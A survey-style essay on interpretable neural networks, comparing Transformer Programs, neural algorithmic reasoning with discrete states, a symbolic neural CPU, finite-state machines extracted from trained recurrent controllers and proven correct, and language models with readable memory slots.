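Friedman and colleagues' best reversal program had 1,893 lines, or 713 after a script removed redundant code. The central steps of the hand-written version fit into three statements. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) tried to shorten the programs by changing the attention and how soft choices become discrete. Its ranking program has 894 lines instead of 1,334 and gets 80.80 per cent of tokens right instead of 76.44. A program that classifies questions shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, with slightly lower accuracy. However, when *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* implemented these changes for ranking, average token accuracy fell from 81.78 to 64.98 per cent.

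Lai-Dang and colleagues treat shorter programs as more interpretable, but line counts do not measure how well readers understand a program. The only direct reports from readers seem to be informal. Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues reproduced the original experiments in a student project, described in *Learning Transformer Programs even better*. They found the logic of a 300-line sorting program hard to follow and could not draw firm conclusions from the code, though they say their inexperience with RASP may have contributed.

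No published study appears to have tested whether people understand Transformer Programs better than ordinary transformers. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) describes a suitable method, in which 50 computer science students read short functions and predicted their outputs. Researchers could give one group a Transformer Program and another an ordinary transformer with the usual probing tools, then ask both groups to predict outputs or the effects of edits. However, the functions in that experiment had fewer than 15 lines, and the ranking programs are more than 130 times as long.

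### Transformer Programs on the four tests

| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Pass for values, mixed for meanings | Anyone can print a variable, but a value such as 13 needs decoding from the program |
| Complete | Pass for all the variables together | Layers exchange information only through variables, though a single variable can have many alternatives |
| Used | Mixed | The code gives the exact effect of any edit, but the effect may contradict the variable's apparent meaning |
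| Checkable | Pass for some small domains | Five histogram models are correct on all 335,922 inputs, but longer inputs remain unchecked |

### Short programs from ordinary transformers

A transformer may not need named variables to yield readable code. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small ordinary transformers after training. They first rewrote the network as an equivalent program with a separate variable for each path that information can take. This required replacing the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its vectors, with simpler linear ones. They then removed every part that had little effect on the output.

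For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, the first version of the program had 16,201,616 lines and the final version had three. The final version counts the symbols and gives the highest score to the most common one. On eight algorithmic tasks, some networks handled inputs longer than those in training. The method worked for those networks on all eight tasks, but it failed for networks that could not handle longer inputs. In a set of formal languages, networks handled longer strings for 14 languages, and the method worked for 9 of them.

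The contrast with Transformer Programs is clearest in sorting. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the current one. In Friedman and colleagues' sorting program, one head attends to a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones, and the classifier combines many such clues. Part of the difference may arise because each value in a Transformer Program can match only one other value, which makes "larger than" hard to express. Friedman and colleagues tried looser matching rules and found the resulting programs harder to understand.

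Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the network's outputs on at least 90 per cent of sampled inputs, so an extracted program may disagree with its network on the rest. A Transformer Program's code matches its hardened network exactly, including any clumsy rules and mistakes. This exactness matters more than a short program for finding a rare error like the one with seven copies of 4.

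*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tries to extract short programs from a network with explicit variables. Each variable in its Discrete Transformer is a single number. Attention copies numbers between positions, and small networks, which usually read only two numbers each, do the arithmetic. After training, software searches for a formula that fits each small network's inputs and outputs, such as 2u + v. The formula can replace a long lookup table with one line, but it is fitted to examples and may not match the network on other inputs. The variables can also take any real value, which again makes leakage possible.

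## Networks trained to copy an algorithm's states

Training determines what the values in a Transformer Program mean, so readers may have to decode them. Designers can avoid this with trace supervision, in which they choose the meanings themselves and train the network on the correct intermediate states as well as the correct final answer. For parity, the training data would include the parity after every bit, not only after the last one.

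In neural algorithmic reasoning, the correct states come from a textbook algorithm. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) describes the field as the art of building networks that can execute algorithms. Unlike an ordinary trained network, a good sorting algorithm is guaranteed to work on lists of any length. The standard design has an encoder that turns the input into hidden-state vectors, a processor that updates the vectors once for each step of the algorithm, and a decoder that reads the answer from them. CLRS, a widely used benchmark, also supplies the algorithm's intermediate states, known as hints, and the network learns to predict them at each step.

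### Correct hints beside a hidden state

Predicting hints does not force a network to compute with them, because the hidden vectors also pass from step to step. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the standard CLRS network on insertion sort, which builds a sorted list by inserting one item at a time. Its error on the final answer fell quickly, but its error on the hints hardly changed over 1,000 training steps.

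They then applied the network's answer decoder to its vectors before the end of the run. Of 64 lists of 16 numbers, the decoder gave 32 fully sorted at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Real insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. The network had found a shortcut to the answer, another case of bypass, so its hints were not a record of how it sorted.

A network that reproduces every hint in training can still compute incorrectly on new inputs. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) studied breadth-first search on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. The search starts at one node, reaches its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. The hint is the set of nodes reached so far. In 6 of 23 training runs, the network reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on larger graphs that were both deep and densely connected. After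 some correct steps, it marked nodes as reached before the search had got to them.

The hidden vectors carried this error. Clearing them every four steps, while keeping the visible set of reached nodes, fixed five of the six networks. A version that carried no hidden vector between steps passed the same tests in all 23 runs.

Without the hidden memory, the network still got only 69 per cent of nodes right on another set of large graphs. The original network got 58 per cent right, and 100 per cent once the researchers removed one input, the number of edges at each node. A single step can therefore go wrong when it receives numbers that were rare in training.

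### One step with discrete states

The network in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) discretises after each step, so every node and edge has one of a finite set of states. It uses hard attention, so each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour or from itself. Numbers such as edge lengths are kept outside the states and can affect which neighbour a node attends to, but not what the message contains.

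Take a graph with four nodes, where node 1 connects to nodes 2 and 3, and both of these connect to node 4. In simplified form, a breadth-first search from node 1 goes like this:

| Step | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reached | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| 1 | reached | reached from 1 | reached from 1 | not reached |
| 2 | reached | reached from 1 | reached from 1 | reached from 2 |

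In step 2, node 4 has two reached neighbours. Their states are equally important, so the node numbers break the tie and node 4 attends to node 2. Node 4 then receives the message "reached" and changes its state. The edge between the two nodes also changes state, to record that the search came to node 4 from node 2.

Shortest-path search needs arithmetic as well. The discrete states control switches, each set to 0 or 1, that keep a number, add 1 to it or push it to a neighbouring node or edge. The new number at node i is

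sᵢ′ = inc(i) + keep(i) × sᵢ + Σ push(j→i) × sⱼᵢ

Here sⱼᵢ is the number on the edge from j to i, and a similar rule updates the edges. Suppose a node is at distance 3 from the start and the edge to the next node has length 4. One update adds the 3 to the edge's 4, so the edge holds 7, and the next update passes the 7 to the next node.

The network only has to learn the switches, because the addition is ordinary arithmetic. The training data include the correct states and numbers after each step, but not the switch settings or the neighbour each node should attend to, so the network has to learn those.

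### From 16 nodes to every graph

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their networks on six graph algorithms, using random graphs of at most 16 nodes, and tested them on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. Over five training runs, the networks made no mistakes on any algorithm at any size. A single network trained on all six algorithms also had perfect scores. Without discretisation, the same design did no better than ordinary networks.

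These are the results for one of those ordinary networks, a Pointer Graph Network:

| Task | Correct nodes, 16-node graphs | Correct nodes, 1,600-node graphs | Fully correct graphs, 1,600 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 98.5% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | 99.3% | 84.5% | 0% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 96.4% | 66.8% | 0% |
| Depth-first search | 82.0% | 23.1% | 0% |

Finitely many states also make a proof possible. In the simplified search above, a node is either reached or not, and it receives a message from one node that is either reached or not. That makes four cases:

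| Node's state | Message | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| not reached | not reached | not reached |
| not reached | reached | reached |
| reached | not reached | reached |
| reached | reached | reached |

Even in a graph of a million nodes, each node has one of two states and receives one message, so the same four cases cover it. If a node attended to a blend of its neighbours, the number of possible messages would grow with the graph. The same argument applies to the parity machine.

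The real networks have longer lists because their edges have states too. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked the possible transitions in their trained networks, and also checked that the numbers affect attention only by breaking ties between equally important states. Together, these checks show that each network follows its algorithm on a graph of any size, so the algorithm's proof of correctness applies to the network.

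This guarantee does not cover when to stop, because the number of steps comes from running the original algorithm outside the network. Training is also not guaranteed to find the right transitions, so someone has to check each newly trained network.

### Training without the traces

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried to train discrete networks on breadth-first search using only the final answers. They varied the number of states, the size of the training graphs and other settings, but no network reached a perfect score on the validation graphs.

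The researchers then tried to work out how the best networks used their states. A network with k node states tended to use them to record distance from the start, one state per distance, which worked only for the first k layers of the search. The correct algorithm needs only two node states, however deep the graph is. Discretisation had made the state finite, but it had not made its meaning clear or the algorithm general. The researchers had to decode the states much as they would in other networks.

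Even a full trace is sometimes not enough. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a discrete network for insertion sort in which each item has one of six states, such as "item being inserted" or "its left neighbour". They trained it on lists of 16 numbers, and it correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers.

This network must detect that the current item has reached its place before moving to the next one. That depends on a comparison that may be far away in the list, so a shared node collects information from the whole list. When the researchers supervised only the items' states and numbers, the network sorted none of the lists correctly, even at length 16. It succeeded once they also trained the shared node to signal whether the current insertion had finished. The information needed for this signal was already available, but the researchers had to identify and label it.

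### A processor with named operations

Silva's symbolic neural CPU applies trace supervision to small programs. In the main version, each register holds 16 numbers between 0 and 1. An instruction names an operation, two source registers and a destination register, as in "ADD R1, R2 → R3". The network carries it out in three stages:

1. Fixed formulas compute the results of all eight operations on the two source registers.
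2. A small network called the router scores the operations, and the system keeps the result y of the highest-scoring one.
3. A mask lets y into the destination register d and leaves every other register as it was.

The update rule for register q is therefore

r′(q) = y if q = d, and r(q) otherwise

If a number in R1 is 0.5 and the matching number in R2 is 0.25, the instruction above puts 0.75 in R3. Training penalises wrong register values and wrong operations at every step.

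Another version rounds each result to one of 256 levels before writing it, to simulate low-precision hardware. It would store 0.75 as 191/255, or about 0.749. This rounding is intended, but it looks like an error when compared with a full-precision reference machine. Silva therefore also compares this version with a matched replay, in which a separate reference machine runs the same program with the same rounding.

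The networks trained on programs of 10 to 60 instructions. On programs of 1,000 instructions, the full-precision version produced exactly the right registers. The main rounded version chose the right operation at every step. Its final values differed from the full-precision reference by 0.0025 on average, but only 70 per cent of programs ended with every value within 0.01 of the reference.

Silva used the matched replay on five test sets that mixed familiar and new tasks and lengths. On the hardest set, 52 per cent of programs ended within 0.01 of the full-precision reference, but every program matched the replay exactly, so rounding explains the whole difference. A person who had only the final values could easily have mistaken that difference for faulty reasoning.

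### How much the neural processor learns

The router receives the name of the operation as part of its input, so when the instruction is ADD, it gets the label ADD and has to choose ADD. Silva says that the score in this set-up measures whether the network carries out a supplied instruction, not whether it can infer a missing one. The register numbers also come straight from the instruction, and the fixed formulas are the same ones the reference machine uses. A router that copied its label would get a perfect score, so the readable choice of operation largely repeats the program.

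Even this copying depended on supervising the choice of operation. In an ablation, Silva removed the penalty for wrong operations but kept the penalties for wrong register values. On programs of 200 instructions, the router chose the named operation in only 74.5 per cent of steps, and the average final error rose from 0 to 0.041. During training, the network can blend the results of several operations, so it can get close to the right values without choosing the right operation.

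Some of the wrong choices may have been harmless, because AND and MUL use the same formula, which multiplies the two sources. The full-precision network also chose the wrong label in about 4 per cent of steps in its longest programs, yet its register values stayed exact. Silva suggests that it sometimes picked a different operation with the same result. A log of these choices would contain mistakes that had no effect on the computation.

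The hidden-opcode tasks are a better test of what the network can work out for itself. They remove the operation's name and require the network to infer it from the registers and the pattern of the task, which may involve copying a value after a delay or reversing a stored list. These are the average final errors on new tasks with new lengths:

| Network | Final error |
|---|---|
| Main design | 0.343 |
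| Without external memory | 0.364 |
| With a memory for register values | 0.301 |
| With that memory and rounding | 0.243 |

For comparison, two numbers picked evenly at random between 0 and 1 differ by 0.333 on average. In another hidden-opcode program that Silva shows, the network chose the right operation in 97.5 per cent of steps, but Silva selected this example partly for its high agreement. The failures show that the near-perfect operation log in the main experiment depends on having the program's labels, though they don't count against named registers themselves, since every wrong value is still easy to see.

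An experiment with instructions from RISC-V, a real processor standard, supports the same conclusion. A network had to predict how each instruction would affect the program's position, the memory and the registers. At first, it got every decision right in 30.4 per cent of new programs. That rate rose to 92.2 per cent after Silva gave the network decoded instructions and facts such as whether a branch condition held. On programs longer than those in training, the rate rose from 1.8 to 69.2 per cent. Much of this gain came because Silva worked out parts of the answer before giving the network its input.

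### A network built by hand

The limiting case is *Modular Neural Computer* (Leon, 2026), a network whose designer specifies everything, including the weights, by hand instead of training it. The network stores single numbers in memory cells with fixed roles, such as "current index" or "smallest value so far". At each step, a controller reads a few control cells and switches on exactly one module to compute the new values, while all the others output 0.

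Here is how it finds the smallest number in the list 5, 3, 8:

| Step | Active module | Index afterwards | Smallest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initialise | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | Update | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Update | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Stop | 4 | 3 |

The update module uses the formula min(x, y) = (x + y − |x − y|)/2, which a small network can compute exactly. For 5 and 3, this gives (8 − 2)/2 = 3. After the system has processed the first i numbers, the memory cell holds the smallest of them. The first step makes this true and each update keeps it true, so the answer is correct for every list that fits in memory. Leon gives a similar argument for a version that sorts.

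The hand-built approach is much narrower for A*, an algorithm that searches for the shortest route through a graph. Leon derives the network's weights from a list of all the valid states and transitions for one seven-node graph. The network finds the shortest route, but a different graph would need new weights. A reader can follow every step but won't learn anything the designer didn't already know.

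### The three systems on the four tests

| Test | Discrete graph networks | Symbolic neural CPU | Modular Neural Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | Pass: states have the algorithm's meanings | Pass: registers and operations have names | Pass: every memory cell has a fixed role |
| Complete | Pass between steps, but the step count comes from outside | Fail: the controller also carries a hidden vector, which can affect the choice of operation | Pass |
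| Used | Pass: each step can use only the declared states and numbers | Pass for registers, mixed for operations, since AND and MUL have the same effect | Pass |
| Checkable | Pass for each step on every graph | Fail so far: the results come from sampled programs | Pass for lists that fit in memory, but only one graph for A* |

### What the correct states cost

The discrete graph networks offer the best combination of learning and proof so far, but their training data come from algorithms that already solve the same problems. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge this about sorting, which they treat as a controlled setting for studying faithful computation. Someone who only wants a sorted list can use the original program, which is simpler and needs no interpretation.

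Veličković and Blundell propose copying a known algorithm to avoid losing information when applying it to real data. A route-finding program, for example, needs a single number for each road, and reducing live traffic data to that number may discard information that matters. They propose training a processor on the clean textbook problem, freezing it, and then training a new encoder to feed it real data. The processor works with long vectors so that the encoder does not have to compress each road into one number.

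A discrete processor lacks that advantage because it accepts only the states and numbers that its designer chose. An encoder for traffic data would therefore seem to face the old bottleneck again. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova leave real-world data to future work. The small set of states that makes their proof possible may also make the network harder to use where the textbook algorithm works poorly.

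Trace supervision also needs someone to write down the right states before training. Textbooks provide them for graph search, although insertion sort needed an extra label that the researchers had not expected. Nobody has such a list for most of what language models do. Papazov and colleagues instead train a neural controller first and extract its discrete states afterwards.

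## Recurrent controllers turned into finite-state machines after training

A designer can also leave the states unspecified, train a recurrent network, and then look for a finite-state machine in it. Researchers have tried this since the 1990s. One early method divides each coordinate of the hidden vector into intervals and treats every combination of intervals as a state. Even with two intervals per coordinate, a vector of 50 coordinates has 2⁵⁰ combinations.

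In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) avoided this explosion in the number of states by querying the network. Their algorithm checks which strings the network accepts, builds the smallest machine that fits, and searches for a string that one accepts and the other rejects. They tried it on nine GRUs, each trained on a random language that a ten-state machine can recognise. Within 30 seconds, it produced machines of 10 or 11 states for eight of them. The interval method had not finished after 1,000 seconds and had often produced more than 60,000 states.

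The search also found mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. A network trained to recognise simple email addresses was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, but it accepted "25.net". Weiss and colleagues warn that a machine may still differ from its network even when the search finds no more disagreements.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, went from hidden vectors to Python code. In a small recurrent network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden vectors formed four clusters. Their method recoded each cluster as two bits and searched for short formulas that reproduce the network's steps:

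```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d        # output bit: parity of the three bits
next_b = b + c + d > 1    # carry bit
```

Here c and d are the next two input bits and b is the carry. The researchers used Dafny, a proof tool, to show that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof does not cover the network the program came from.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks that recurrent networks had learned perfectly. It failed when a network stored continuous quantities, as in finding the most frequent number in a list. Even a successful extraction could be hard to read without the method's clean-up steps. For the sum of the last five numbers, skipping those steps produced a program that starts with a = 198, b = −11 and d = 483. With them, the program's five variables hold the last five numbers.

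### A visible grid and a hidden controller

Papazov and colleagues keep most of the working memory outside the network, on an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops.

The researchers first wrote an expert for each task by hand, a finite-state machine that carries out, for example, schoolbook addition. The training records show what the expert read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its states. These records provide less help than trace supervision, but much more than the final answers alone.

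Most of their controllers are Differentiable Finite-State Transducers, or DFSTs, which have three matrices for each symbol x:

- new hidden vector: hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁
- scores for what to write: B[xₜ] hₜ₋₁
- scores for where to move: C[xₜ] hₜ₋₁

The controller takes the highest-scoring write and the highest-scoring move. A DFST could copy an 11-state expert with 11 coordinates, setting the current state's coordinate to 1 and the others to 0. Each matrix A[x] would then move the 1 to the next state's coordinate.

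Training does not have to find this version, because any reversible linear recoding of the vector gives the same actions if the matrices change to match. Similarly, a transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing its outputs if the weights are adjusted. A controller with only 8 coordinates learned binary addition well, so its coordinates cannot correspond one to one to the expert's 11 states.

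### Adding 1 and 1

The expert for binary addition starts with 1 + 1 in three neighbouring cells. In the row below, it puts another + under the first number to mark the column it is working on. After eight steps, it is about to read the second number. These are the next six steps:

| Step | Expert's state | Reads | Writes | Moves | Top row afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 1 | blank | down | 1 + |
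| 10 | 5 | blank | blank | left | 1 + |
| 11 | 5 | blank | blank | left | 1 + |
| 12 | 5 | + | + | up | 1 + |
| 13 | 5 | 1 | 0 | left | 0 + |
| 14 | 6 | blank | 1 | down | 1 0 + |

The expert then finds no more digits to add, erases both plus signs and stops after step 26, leaving 10, which is 2 in binary.

At step 9, the expert erases the second number. Until step 13, that digit is stored only in the expert's state, where 5 means "carrying a 1". If the sum were 1 + 0, the expert would be in state 4, but the grid, the position and the next three actions would be the same. The grid after step 9 therefore does not show which sum the expert is computing.

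A trained controller that follows the expert has to keep the same digit in its hidden vector. The vector and the grid together determine everything that happens next, so copying the vector from a 1 + 0 run into a 1 + 1 run after step 9 must change the answer.

### From 3 digits to 5,000

| Task | Expert's states | Training records | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
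| Binary addition | 11 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

The best DFSTs passed at every length in the last column, which lists the longest lengths the researchers tested. To pass, a controller had to match all of the expert's actions on ten random pairs of numbers and on all pairs of numbers made of one repeated digit. Adding two numbers made of 5,000 nines takes 50,070,010 steps.

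Success depended on the training schedule. All nine schedules for binary addition produced controllers that passed the test on random pairs of 5,000-digit numbers, but only five of these controllers also passed the test on repeated digits.

The most ambitious task was to simulate any Turing machine, a standard model of computation in which a finite controller works on an unlimited tape. The grid holds the simulated machine's instructions as a table, and the controller looks up and executes each one. A DFST with 4,335 parameters learned this from 75 records of five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran those five programs and five new ones correctly on inputs of 500 symbols. Because the program is on the grid, anyone can read it, and running a new program requires no retraining.

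The DFST's design does not seem essential. Papazov and colleagues also trained a plain recurrent network and a GRU on the two binary tasks, with as many records as they used for the DFSTs. Both reached 5,000 digits in addition and 1,000 in multiplication. The visible grid and the recorded actions therefore probably matter more than the type of recurrent network. The networks differed in size and training settings, so the results do not show which type learns best.

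### A wrong machine that passes every short test

A controller can match the training records without having learned to add. Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state machine that counts the digits of the first number and stops at the fourth. It takes the same actions as the expert on all 196 pairs of binary numbers with up to three digits. Given 1111 + 1, it stops after four steps and leaves the sum unchanged.

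Many of the trained networks were large enough to represent this machine but learned a rule that works on long numbers. The researchers do not know why training favours the better rule.

Longer tests would reveal this machine's failure, but another machine could fail only on still longer ones. The paper proves that no general procedure can take two such machines and compute how long the tests need to be.

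### Two ways to extract the states

The first method groups similar hidden vectors. It runs the trained controller on sample inputs and links any two vectors closer than a chosen distance. Each connected group becomes a state. If vectors in one group lead to different groups after the same symbol, the method merges those groups. If vectors in one group lead to different actions, it halves the distance and starts again. A standard algorithm then merges states that behave identically.

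The second method needs a variant called the Softmax DFST, in which every column of the matrices is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. After ordinary training, the researchers add a penalty for each column:

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.48. For 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.02, and it reaches 0 only when one option has all the probability. As the weight on this penalty grows, each column puts nearly all its probability on one option. The researchers then keep the most probable next state, write and move in each case.

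Neither method uses the expert's states. These are the sizes of the resulting machines:

| Task | Expert | Grouped vectors | Largest probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | none |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | none |
| Simulating Turing machines | 15 | 44 | 28 |

Two entries are missing because the Softmax DFSTs could not learn even small training sets for the decimal tasks.

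The extracted machines are larger than the experts partly because they use separate states for situations that an expert covers with one. The expert for binary addition stays in state 5 while it carries a 1, but the extracted 22-state machine has separate states for having just picked up the 1, taking it to the marked column, and adding it there.

### What the eight proofs cover

Each of the eight extracted machines is proven to take exactly the same actions as its expert on every valid input. The arithmetic proofs cover numbers of any length, including pairs of unequal length and numbers with leading zeros. The other two proofs cover every correctly encoded Turing machine that works with binary inputs.

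For binary addition, the proof divides the expert's work into 27 phases, such as carrying a 1 to the marked column. For each phase, it lists the symbols that can appear and the matching states of the extracted machine. For the 22-state machine, 50 checks then confirm that the expert and the extracted machine write the same symbol, make the same move and reach matching states. So if the two start in matching states, they continue to match at every step.

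The proof also has to show that the 27 phases cover every possible addition. It uses the fact that, at the start and after every round, the top row of the grid holds the first number plus the value of the digits of the second number that the expert has processed so far.

The largest proof, for decimal multiplication, needs 1,509 checks. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers verified them, and a program runs the finite checks.

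Extraction can leave gaps because grouping records only the transitions that occur in the sample runs. The 44-state machine that simulates Turing machines has no rule for starting on an empty tape, so its proof excludes empty inputs. The 28-state version has a rule for every symbol in every state, and its proof covers empty inputs too.

### From the extracted machine back to the network

A proof about an extracted machine applies to the original network only if the two always behave the same way. For grouped vectors, Papazov and colleagues have to assume that no further run would change the machine, for example by adding a transition. In the Turing machine task, the machine stopped changing by run 23 of 100, which makes the assumption plausible. The evidence is weaker for decimal multiplication, where the machine was still changing shortly before run 1,870 of 2,000.

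For the Softmax DFSTs, the assumption concerns small errors. Ideally, the hidden vector has a 1 for the current state and 0 everywhere else. Let ε be the largest total deviation from this ideal at any step of any run, ρ the largest rounding error in a score, and μ the smallest lead of a correct action over its rivals when the vector is ideal. The network always chooses the same action as the extracted machine if

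ε + 2ρ < μ

The deviation can reduce the lead by at most ε, and rounding can change each of the two competing scores by ρ. When the columns are nearly all-or-nothing, μ is close to 1, so the network can tolerate a fairly large deviation.

It is difficult to show that the deviation stays small forever. After the penalty stage, the largest probability in every column for the arithmetic tasks was within about a ten-millionth of 1. But if each step moved a ten-millionth of the probability away from the right state and none returned, less than 1 per cent would remain there after 50 million steps. The researchers found no disagreements between the extracted machines and the experts in their sample runs, but those runs do not settle what the networks do.

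The discrete graph networks avoid this problem because they discretise their states at every step. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) discretised the states after training by inserting a small network into the memory path of a trained game-playing network. The added network forces each stored number to be −1, 0 or 1, so the modified network runs on discrete states, although it may not behave exactly like the original.

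### Small machines that mislead

After merging equivalent states, Koul and colleagues obtained a machine with only three memory states that played the video game Pong perfectly. This result seemed to show that the network needed no memory and simply reacted to the screen.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, examined such machines before the merging. One of their Pong machines had 383 states, and its next state never depended on the screen. It played a fixed sequence of moves, which worked because the game always unfolded the same way. Merging had preserved the machine's actions but combined situations that look quite different to a person, which hid the strategy.

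The adding machines have a milder version of this problem. In the 17-state machine, state 13 occurs at step 9 of the example, just before the machine picks up the 1, and again at step 11, while it carries the 1 away. The machine can reuse the state because it reads a digit the first time and a blank the second. A person who labelled state 13 "about to pick up a digit" would be wrong at step 11. The 22-state machine uses different states for the two situations, so it is easier to read despite being larger. Both machines have complete proofs of correctness, so such a proof does not guarantee that the states are easy to name.

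### The controller before and after extraction

| Test | Trained DFST with its grid | Extracted machine with its grid |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Partly: the grid is visible, but the hidden vector needs decoding | Pass for values, mixed for meanings: some states have no simple description |
| Complete | Fail for the grid alone, pass for the grid and hidden vector together | Pass: the state, the grid and the position determine every later step |
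| Used | Pass for the whole hidden vector | Pass: the transition table gives the effect of any edit to a state it covers |
| Checkable | Only under the stability assumptions | Pass for all valid inputs |

### What made the extraction possible

These results weaken the case for building explicit state into a network from the start. Unlike the discrete graph networks, the DFSTs learned without predefined states, and the researchers could still prove the resulting machines correct. The tasks differ, so the comparison is indirect, but the results show that designers do not always have to choose the controller's states in advance.

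However, the extracted machines were readable largely because the visible grid held the numbers, so the controller had to store only its place in the procedure and perhaps a digit or a carry. A controller that kept a 20-bit running total in its own vector would need more than a million states, too many for anyone to read as a list. The designer had already made most of the computation explicit by putting it in the grid, and extraction made the small hidden part readable.

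The training records also came from a finite-state expert, so there was a small machine to find. When a network has learned something more complicated, extraction can fail. On the email network, Weiss and colleagues' method ran out of time after producing a 134-state machine that was almost useless on the training strings. They suspect that no small machine could represent what the network had learned.

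The approach also depends on someone who can demonstrate the task one action at a time. This is easier than labelling every internal state, but for addition it required a complete algorithm. If nobody knows how to break a task into such steps, there would be no expert to record and no reference machine to use in the proof.

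## Language models with dedicated slots, compared with decoding ordinary ones

A language model can't be trained to copy such an expert, because nobody can write out the correct steps for predicting the next word of a news article. Designers can still build visible parts into the model, and training then determines what each part does. Of three designs from 2026 that try this, one replaces attention, another replaces the multilayer perceptrons, and the third rebuilds both from simple logical operations.

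### Channels in place of attention

Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replace attention with 32 channels in each layer. Each channel has a prototype, a vector that the model learns in training. At each token, a layer does three things:

1. Write: it compares the token's vector with the 32 prototypes and divides a total weight of 1 among the channels, giving more to closer matches.
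2. Average: each channel keeps a running average of what earlier tokens wrote to it, in which older tokens count for less.
3. Read: it compares the current token with the prototypes again and returns a blend of the channels' averages.

Each channel has its own decay factor β, and a token's contribution halves after −ln 2 / ln β further tokens, which is about 7 tokens if β is 0.9 and 69 if β is 0.99. Channels with short half-lives tend to respond to local elements such as punctuation.

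An ordinary transformer can look up any earlier token separately. This model has only the averages, plus a short window over the last few tokens in its first two layers. Its memory therefore has a fixed size, like that of a recurrent network. How strongly each token writes to each channel is visible, but the content written is an unlabelled vector, as in the slots of a Neural Turing Machine. In the largest, 12-layer model, the averages contain 98,304 numbers in total.

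That model has a perplexity of 29.5, meaning it predicts text about as well as if it were choosing among 29.5 equally likely tokens at each step. An ordinary transformer of the same depth and width, trained on the same data, reaches 25.8. The fixed memory seems to hurt more on long texts. In smaller models, doubling the context to 2,048 tokens raised the Prototype Transformer's perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0 and lowered the ordinary transformer's from 62.7 to 61.9. However, a language model acting as judge preferred the larger Prototype Transformer's text.

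Yordanov and colleagues disabled some of the channels to test whether they do what they appear to do. One prototype in layer 9 responds to passages about women. Without it, the probability of the word "women" in the test sentences fell by 3.1 per cent on average and by 16.6 per cent at most. The average fall was 10.0 per cent for a "New Zealand" prototype but 0.7 per cent for one about mental health, so the labels predict the direction of the effect but not its size. In most cases, the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed.

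In another, less encouraging experiment, they took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one altered by a typo or a synonym, for example, and made the altered sentence use the original's channel weights. If those weights accounted for the difference between the model's two predictions, the predictions should have moved closer together. Across the seven kinds of change, the average relative improvement ranged from −9 to 1 per cent, although more than half of the pairs improved for five of the seven. I take this as a sign that much of the relevant information is in the vectors, which nobody can read directly, rather than in the routing.

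### Moves between landmarks

*Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma, 2026) keeps attention but replaces the multilayer perceptron in each of its 16 layers with 128 landmark vectors, called centroids, and a table of preferred moves between them. The layer represents the token's position as a mixture of nearby centroids and selects a target mixture. It then subtracts the current mixture from the target, rescales the difference, and adds it to the residual stream. For example, if a token is at 0.9A + 0.1B and its target is 0.2A + 0.8C, the difference before rescaling is 0.8C − 0.7A − 0.1B.

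The table of moves has limited influence on where a token goes, although it looks like the most readable part, since a person could draw it as a map. To choose the target, the layer scores how well each centroid suits the current token, adds a number between 0 and 1 from the table, and turns the totals into weights with exponentials. The table can therefore change the ratio between two centroids' weights by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, while the other score has no such limit. Training also penalises tables that concentrate on a few moves, which makes large effects less likely.

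The model has 82.2 million parameters and a perplexity of 36.58, compared with 26.85 for an ordinary transformer with 103.0 million parameters. Part of this gap comes from the ordinary model being a quarter larger, and it is unknown how much comes from the design.

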